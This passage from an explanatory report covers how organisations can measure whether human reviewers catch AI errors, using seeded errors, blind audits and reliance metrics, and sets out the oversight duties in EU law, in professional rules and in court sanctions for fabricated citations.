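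This estimate works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot. A test made up entirely of wrong doses wouldn't show whether doctors would notice that a summary leaves out a stomach bleed. Seeding real errors from past outputs works better, ideally in the proportions in which they occur. The test also needs outputs known to be correct, because a doctor who objects to everything will catch all 50 errors. The experts in the EduPanel study, who also caught 44% of seeded errors, objected to 10% of the correct scores.

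Seeded errors can contaminate real work. If the doctors catch 22 of the 50 wrong doses, the hospital has to stop the 28 they approved from reaching patients. Unlike a projected gun, which disappears from the screen, a seeded dose can end up in an order, a letter to another doctor or the next AI summary. The software should hold each approved seeded output until it has restored the correct version, and someone outside the department should check that no seeded errors remain. Where a mistake could kill someone, testing people on past cases outside live work is safer, although they may check more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested.

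Reviewers can also learn to recognise seeded errors. If every seeded error is a dose ten times too high, doctors will learn to look for that and may miss other errors. If the hospital uses fictional patients, doctors may recognise them by their unusually short records. The catch rate would then rise even if the doctors were no better at finding real errors. People also tend to look harder when they expect to find something. That may be a good reason to seed errors, but the catch rate could fall once the seeding stops.

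### Auditing outputs that passed review

In a blind audit, someone takes a random sample of outputs that reviewers have accepted and checks each one against the evidence, without seeing the first reviewer's notes or reasoning. The audit doesn't add any errors to the work. Lijo defines a defect for this purpose as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation.

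If a share q of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − q)^k. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after k clean audits:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or approximately 3/k

After 100 clean audits, the error rate is therefore below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.85%, the threshold for checking in Lijo's example, takes about 350 clean audits.

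Smaller audits can easily miss a problem. The hospital department described at the start accepted 939 recommendations, eight of them wrong, which is also about 0.85%. An audit of 100 would have a roughly 40% chance of finding no errors. But a department with an error rate of only 0.2% would have about an even chance of failing an audit that requires 350 clean outputs in a row. To allow for one error and still certify a rate below 0.85%, the hospital would need to audit about 560 outputs.

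A random sample also gives little information about small groups of patients. If 5% of patients have kidney disease, a sample of 350 will include only about 17 of them. Even if all 17 recommendations were right, the error rate for these patients could still be as high as 16%. The hospital should sample them separately, since the blood thinner system makes about half of its errors on them.

Auditors miss errors too. If an auditor finds only 60% of them, 350 clean audits show that the error rate is below about 1.4%, not 0.85%. The hospital could test the auditor by planting errors in copies of some of the sampled outputs.

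A low rate of escaped errors can mean that reviewers are catching errors or that the AI rarely makes them. If the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, then 0.5% of accepted outputs will be wrong even if reviewers check nothing. To measure what the review contributes, the hospital can also audit a sample of the AI's outputs before review. If 2% of those are wrong but only 0.85% of the accepted ones are, the review is removing more than half of the errors.

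Lijo recommends also auditing work done without AI, so an organisation can compare the time saved with any extra errors. If using AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile only if a defect wastes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03).

### Whether people follow the right advice

Seeded errors and audits show how many errors get through, but not whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose may have trusted the AI over a correct judgment of their own, or may have believed in the same wrong dose all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tell these apart by having people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They use two measures:

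- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

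Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it judged half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw the words that most influenced that answer.

| | Answer only | Answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
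| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who saw only the answer switched in 29.6% of the cases where they had been wrong. They kept their own answer in the other 70.4%, almost as often as when they had been right, which casts doubt on that interpretation. They were reluctant to change their minds and hardly better than chance at judging when they should. With highlighted words, people switched in 38.9% of cases when the AI was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, which suggests a slight ability to tell the difference.

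An organisation needs both measures because an aid can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that showed only important features. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw examples were less likely to keep a right answer than people who saw no explanation.

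The measures also show when a person and an AI together will do better than the AI alone. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right 80% of the time and an AI that was right 90% of the time disagreed in 26 of 100 cases. The AI was right in 18 of these and the doctor in eight. If the doctor keeps six of those eight right answers (a relative self-reliance of 75%), the pair gets six cases right that the AI alone would get wrong. But each time the doctor sticks to a wrong answer, the pair misses a case the AI alone would get right. The pair therefore does better than the AI alone only if the doctor switches to the AI's answer in more than 12 of the other 18 cases.

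Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first can change how people respond to the advice. If a hospital's doctors normally see the AI's answer straight away, a test that makes them answer first would measure a somewhat different way of working. The hospital also has to know the right answers, so past cases are more suitable than current ones.

### Relying too much or choosing the wrong cases

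A doctor can follow an AI about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate this problem from relying on the AI too much or too little. They define reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and they compare the person's results with two benchmarks. The first is the best possible result from choosing between the two answers case by case with the available information. The second is the best possible result from following the AI exactly as often as this person does.

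The gap between the two benchmarks is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second benchmark and the person's actual result is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

If the evidence in the same 100 cases always reveals who is right, an ideal doctor would follow the AI in 18 of the 26 disagreements and get 98 cases right. The table compares this doctor with two others.

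| | Ideal doctor | Always follows the AI | Follows it in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the doctor follows the AI | 18 | 26 | 18 |
| Right answers out of 100 | 98 | 90 | 88 |
| Lost by relying too much | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Lost by failing to tell good advice from bad | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The third doctor follows the AI as often as the ideal one but does worse than a doctor who follows it every time. This doctor accepts 18 of the AI's answers, five of which are wrong, and rejects eight, five of which are right. Telling this doctor to trust the AI less would probably not help. They need information that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, such as the date of each kidney test. The doctor who always follows the AI might benefit from learning how often it is wrong, but would also have to learn to recognise when it is.

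Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the LSAT questions in the experiment by Bansal's group. Bansal's group had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it somewhat too much, but that nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal person could have known from the evidence. Guo and colleagues mainly used a generous estimate of this, which treats every outcome in the data as knowable. A more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. In a real hospital, some of the AI's errors will look exactly like its right answers, and no doctor should be blamed for missing those.

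A new aid can seem to help without helping people catch more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, and people seem to have simply followed the AI more often when they had them.

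### What logs can show

Software can log which sources a reviewer opens, how long they stay open and when the reviewer approves the output. When reviewers miss seeded errors, the log can suggest why, but it doesn't measure the catch rate.

| | Found the seeded error | Missed the seeded error |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the source that exposes it | The check probably worked | The reviewer looked but didn't notice, so a clearer display or more training may help |
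| Didn't open the source | The reviewer may have known the answer or found it elsewhere | The reviewer probably didn't look, so workload, habit or incentives may be the problem |

Logs are better evidence that someone didn't check than that they did. A doctor who approves a ten-page summary after four seconds can't have read it. If the summary was open for 20 minutes, the doctor may have read it carefully or been doing something else. In the prescribing experiment, many students opened the right drug reference and still prescribed the unsafe medicine. Logs can also miss good checking, such as a doctor phoning the laboratory. If managers reward staff for opening sources, staff will open more of them, whether or not they read them.

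Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, measured how accurately people judged a chatbot's statements, rather than which pages they viewed. They gave 191 adults 12 statements, half of them false, each with a relevant link, an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. When the link was relevant, the researchers scored how often people judged the statement correctly and how often they answered "unsure". They also scored how often people were right when the chatbot provided no useful evidence. These scores can help identify people who fail to use good evidence, but a correct answer doesn't prove that someone used the link, because they may have already known the answer.

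### What people say about their own checking

Asking people whether they check is much easier than measuring whether they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers from Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public information campaigns. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes. Only 13% said they always checked, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

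A quarter of survey respondents said they checked AI output by comparing it with other sources, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may never check an output whose errors are hard to spot. Some respondents didn't check because they used AI only for unimportant things, which may be sensible. The survey covered the general public, so it is weak evidence about professional reviewers.

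In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. The 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line. Thirty-six of these users (64.3%) had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the AI more reported checking less.

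Users who had found such an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also have more chances to find one. Stoiacovici and colleagues also note that the survey can't distinguish complacent users from those who sensibly concentrate on the riskiest outputs. The survey doesn't show how many errors users caught, or whether their estimates of their own checking were accurate.

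Lau and colleagues developed a more careful questionnaire, with 13 items on whether people verify AI outputs, want to understand how AI works and reflect on the wider effects of using it. Scores had almost no correlation with a standard measure of the tendency to present oneself favourably, so they probably don't just reflect boasting. In the chatbot test, people with higher scores judged more statements correctly, but the scores explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy and 2% of the variation in how much people said they had checked. Scores also changed somewhat over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of answers. The questionnaire may be useful for comparing large groups, but a hospital shouldn't use it to decide which doctors can safely review AI outputs.

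Asking people how much they trust an AI has a similar limitation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. In the hotel experiment, trust made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and less likely to keep their own when it was wrong. A high trust rating can therefore accompany better or worse decisions, depending on how often the AI is right.

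Surveys can still show what a log can't, such as what people believe about AI errors, why they skip checks and whether they know the rules. In the Romanian hospital, only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI. A hospital can act on that without knowing anyone's catch rate. If it asks the same questions each year, it can also see whether reported habits are changing.

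Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest testing whether people who report more checking produce documents with fewer errors. A hospital could ask its doctors what share of last month's AI summaries they had checked, then compare their answers with the software's log and a blind audit of the same summaries. If doctors who say they checked 90% let through as many errors as those who say they checked 50%, the hospital will know not to rely on what doctors report.

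## What laws and professional rules require of the reviewer

The main rules on human oversight cover who reviews an AI's output, what that person must be able to do and who answers for a mistake. None of them specifies what share of errors the reviewer must catch, so a hospital that found its doctors caught 44% of the AI's errors could not tell from these rules whether that was good enough. European Union law places most oversight duties on the organisations that build and use AI, while professional rules place them on the individual doctor or lawyer.

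### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

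- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The developer of the blood thinner system might therefore have to tell hospitals that the system is much less reliable for patients with kidney disease, and give doctors a way to refuse a dose. Article 14 requires that doctors be able to understand this limitation and refuse a dose, but it doesn't require them to use these abilities for every patient.

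The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because a second person who defers to the first adds almost nothing. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their freedom.

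According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it has reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to do the job. The Act lists the qualities the person needs, but it sets no minimum training or time per output, and no maximum workload. A hospital could assign a well-qualified doctor and then allow two minutes per patient. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "necessary support".

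In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that buys a dosing system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the high-risk rules applying. The amendments also weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that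 understanding.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the decision to name a psychological bias in law and criticise the Act for placing the duty mainly on developers, when working conditions also contribute to the bias. Awareness may not help much either, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when someone recognises automation bias. An inspector can easily check a training certificate, but testing whether its holder resists wrong answers requires deliberately seeded errors or a similar method.

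### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

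An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, according to the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the guidelines' conditions that oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

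The word "meaningful" comes from this guidance, since Article 22 doesn't use it to describe human involvement. The leading court ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman identified as OQ who couldn't get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

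The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, it would have to explain a score that only the agency understood, and the agency would have no duty to explain it. A reviewer who can't see what an AI output is based on is in much the same position as that lender.

The ruling doesn't define how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it, and the judges didn't assess how carefully bank staff considered each application. Attentive reviewers of a good system may override only 2% of its outputs, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody exercised judgment. But an organisation whose staff follow almost every output needs other evidence that they would override a wrong one. If doctors signed every recommended dose without opening the patient's record, a court might well consider the doses automated decisions. The exceptions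 would also be narrower than for a loan, because the system uses health data.

### Duties of doctors and lawyers

Professional rules don't let a doctor or lawyer pass responsibility to the software. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. Ashoo quotes its April 2024 policy, under which the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results. The policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they must still interpret the recommendation and justify their decision. For the blood thinner, a doctor can't justify the decision just by citing the software's recommendation, but can do so by pointing to the patient's kidney function, her risk of bleeding and the guideline, without knowing how the software works.

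The American Bar Association issued the main guidance for US lawyers, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It applies existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards courts, to generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes the opinion, the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Lawyers who manage a firm must also set clear policies on using GAI.

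The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including the omission of a controlling authority. In other work, a lawyer who has compared an AI's summaries with some of the contracts in a large set, and found them accurate, may not have to read the rest. The opinion doesn't give a sample size. Thirty accurate summaries would show only that the error rate is probably below about 10%, which may be acceptable for sorting contracts but not for advising a client to sign one.

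Neither document is binding law. State medical boards and state courts make and enforce their own rules, often drawing on these national bodies.

### Fabricated citations

It is usually hard to prove that someone failed to check, because a careful reviewer can also miss an error. It is easier to prove when a lawyer cites a court case that doesn't exist, because anyone can search for the case in minutes, and a lawyer who had searched would have found nothing.

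Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. It grew by about five cases a day, though some of the added decisions may be older. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

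These figures can't show how often lawyers fail to check AI output, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Only 116 of the 587 entries for lawyers record a professional sanction. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so banning general chatbots wouldn't solve the problem.

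The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Their briefs in an immigration case had cited several nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and grossly misrepresented real cases. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the lawyers blamed typographical mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI had produced the errors. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission, and that they themselves hadn't checked the citations before filing.

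In the passage Vaquill quotes, the judges also said that a lawyer who learns of an error should "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source". If the two lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their brief, a lighter penalty might have been enough. The Fifth Circuit (2026) had fined another lawyer $2,500 in February for failing to verify a brief written largely by AI and for not being forthcoming when the judges asked about it.

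A correction also has to cover everything that depended on the error. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that it was a cover-up to delete the fake cases but keep the statements of law they had supported. The penalties came to about $110,000, the largest sum in the database for a US case involving a lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first made the problem widely known, lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the missing decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

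Courts are therefore enforcing the duty to check mainly where a breach is easiest to prove. A lawyer can cite only real cases and still misread them or leave out the one that defeats the argument. The judge needs to know the law to notice these errors, and they may look like poor judgment rather than a failure to check. A lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would avoid the most embarrassing penalties but wouldn't complete even the first of Ashoo's three steps, which includes checking whether each source contains what the AI attributes to it.

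### Whether oversight rules ask too much

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. These policies assume that people can reliably recognise an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from the research that people mostly can't. If he is right, the policies make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and they shift blame from the officials and companies responsible for it to the employee who failed to correct it.

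In the hospital department described at the start, blame can shift from the hospital to its doctors. Under the medical boards' policy, the doctors are responsible for the eight wrong recommendations that reached patients, although the hospital chose the system and decided how much time they had to check it. Green would instead require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

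Accountability is one good reason to want a person involved, even for someone who accepts Green's evidence. A named reviewer has to give reasons, and the threat of a penalty makes checking more worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an analyst who bore only a tenth of the loss from an error had no reason to check, and a six-month suspension would change that. The effect in practice is uncertain. Reminding people of their responsibility didn't significantly change how much they checked in the hiring experiment, and the number of lawyers in Charlotin's database has kept rising despite three years of well-publicised penalties, though lawyers' use of AI has probably risen too.

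The right to contest a decision depends less on reviewers spotting errors by themselves. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of an unpaid debt, and the applicant replies that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer then has a specific fact to check and evidence the system lacked, and overrides seem to work best under those conditions. But people can contest only decisions they know about and understand, and hardly anyone will contest an error in their own favour.

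The power to stop a system can be valuable even when reviewers catch few errors. Suppose a software update causes the same kind of dosing error in many patients, and each review has only a 10% chance of catching it. If the reviews are independent, there is a 96% chance that someone will notice by the thirtieth wrong dose, and on average nine will get through before the first catch. If the reviewer who notices can suspend the system, all later patients benefit. If the reviewer can only correct that one dose, 90% of the later errors will still get through. The calculation fails if no reviewer can detect the error, for example because none of them can see the test result that would expose it.

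These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't resolve Green's concern about blame. It would be fairer to judge reviewers by whether they did the checks a competent person would do with the time and evidence available, and to hold the organisation responsible for errors that such checks miss. The sanctions for fake citations fit this division, because the lawyers skipped an easy check and several then misled the court. The medical boards' policy fits it less well, because it could apply to an error that no careful doctor would have found. The AI Act partly addresses Green's concern by placing duties on organisations, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require them to publish evidence that their reviewers catch errors.

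### A record that shows judgment

None of these rules contains a full list of what a reviewer should record. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a log may show only that someone clicked "approve". Under the GDPR guidance, organisations should record how much people are involved in a decision and at what stage. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, but a chart can't show whether the person assigned to oversee the system did so.

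"Reviewed and approved" fails a simple test of a record, because someone could have written it without opening the evidence. The table suggests what the doctor could record about the blood thinner.

| What to record | What it helps to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's role and powers | A competent person could change the decision | Ward doctor, free to change or refuse the dose |
| Any view formed before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer wasn't the starting point | Vomiting and ibuprofen, so kidney function may have fallen |
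| Evidence from outside the AI's output | The reviewer considered the relevant data | Creatinine 1.5 two days ago, from another clinic |
| The comparison that settled the matter | The reviewer judged whether the output fits this patient | System used a kidney function of 52, now about 28, standard dose needs above 50 |
| The decision and what happens next | The reviewer acted on the judgment | Standard dose rejected, test repeated today, kidney specialist by tomorrow morning |
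| What remains unchecked | The reviewer didn't claim more than they knew | Medicines from other pharmacies |
| Who else needs to know | The reviewer reported a fault that could affect others | Told the software team that the other clinic's results are missing |

Reviewers should also give a reason when they accept an output. If a hospital requires reasons only for overrides, accepting becomes the easier choice, and the record will contain no evidence of judgment for most patients. One line can be enough, such as "kidney function 71 yesterday, no bleeding, no interacting medicines, standard dose fits".

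A lawyer can record where they opened each case, the page of each quotation and the point it supports. The record should refer to a copy from the court or a legal publisher, because an AI that invents a case can also invent its text. An AI can also write convincing review notes, so a firm should check a sample of the notes against the sources.

Reviewers should write the entry when they make the decision, since notes written after a complaint are much less convincing. The organisation should usually keep it with the patient's record or the client's file, because a dispute can easily begin after the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. If a dose that looked right at the time turns out to have harmed a patient, the entry can help show that the doctor made a reasonable judgment and didn't simply sign.
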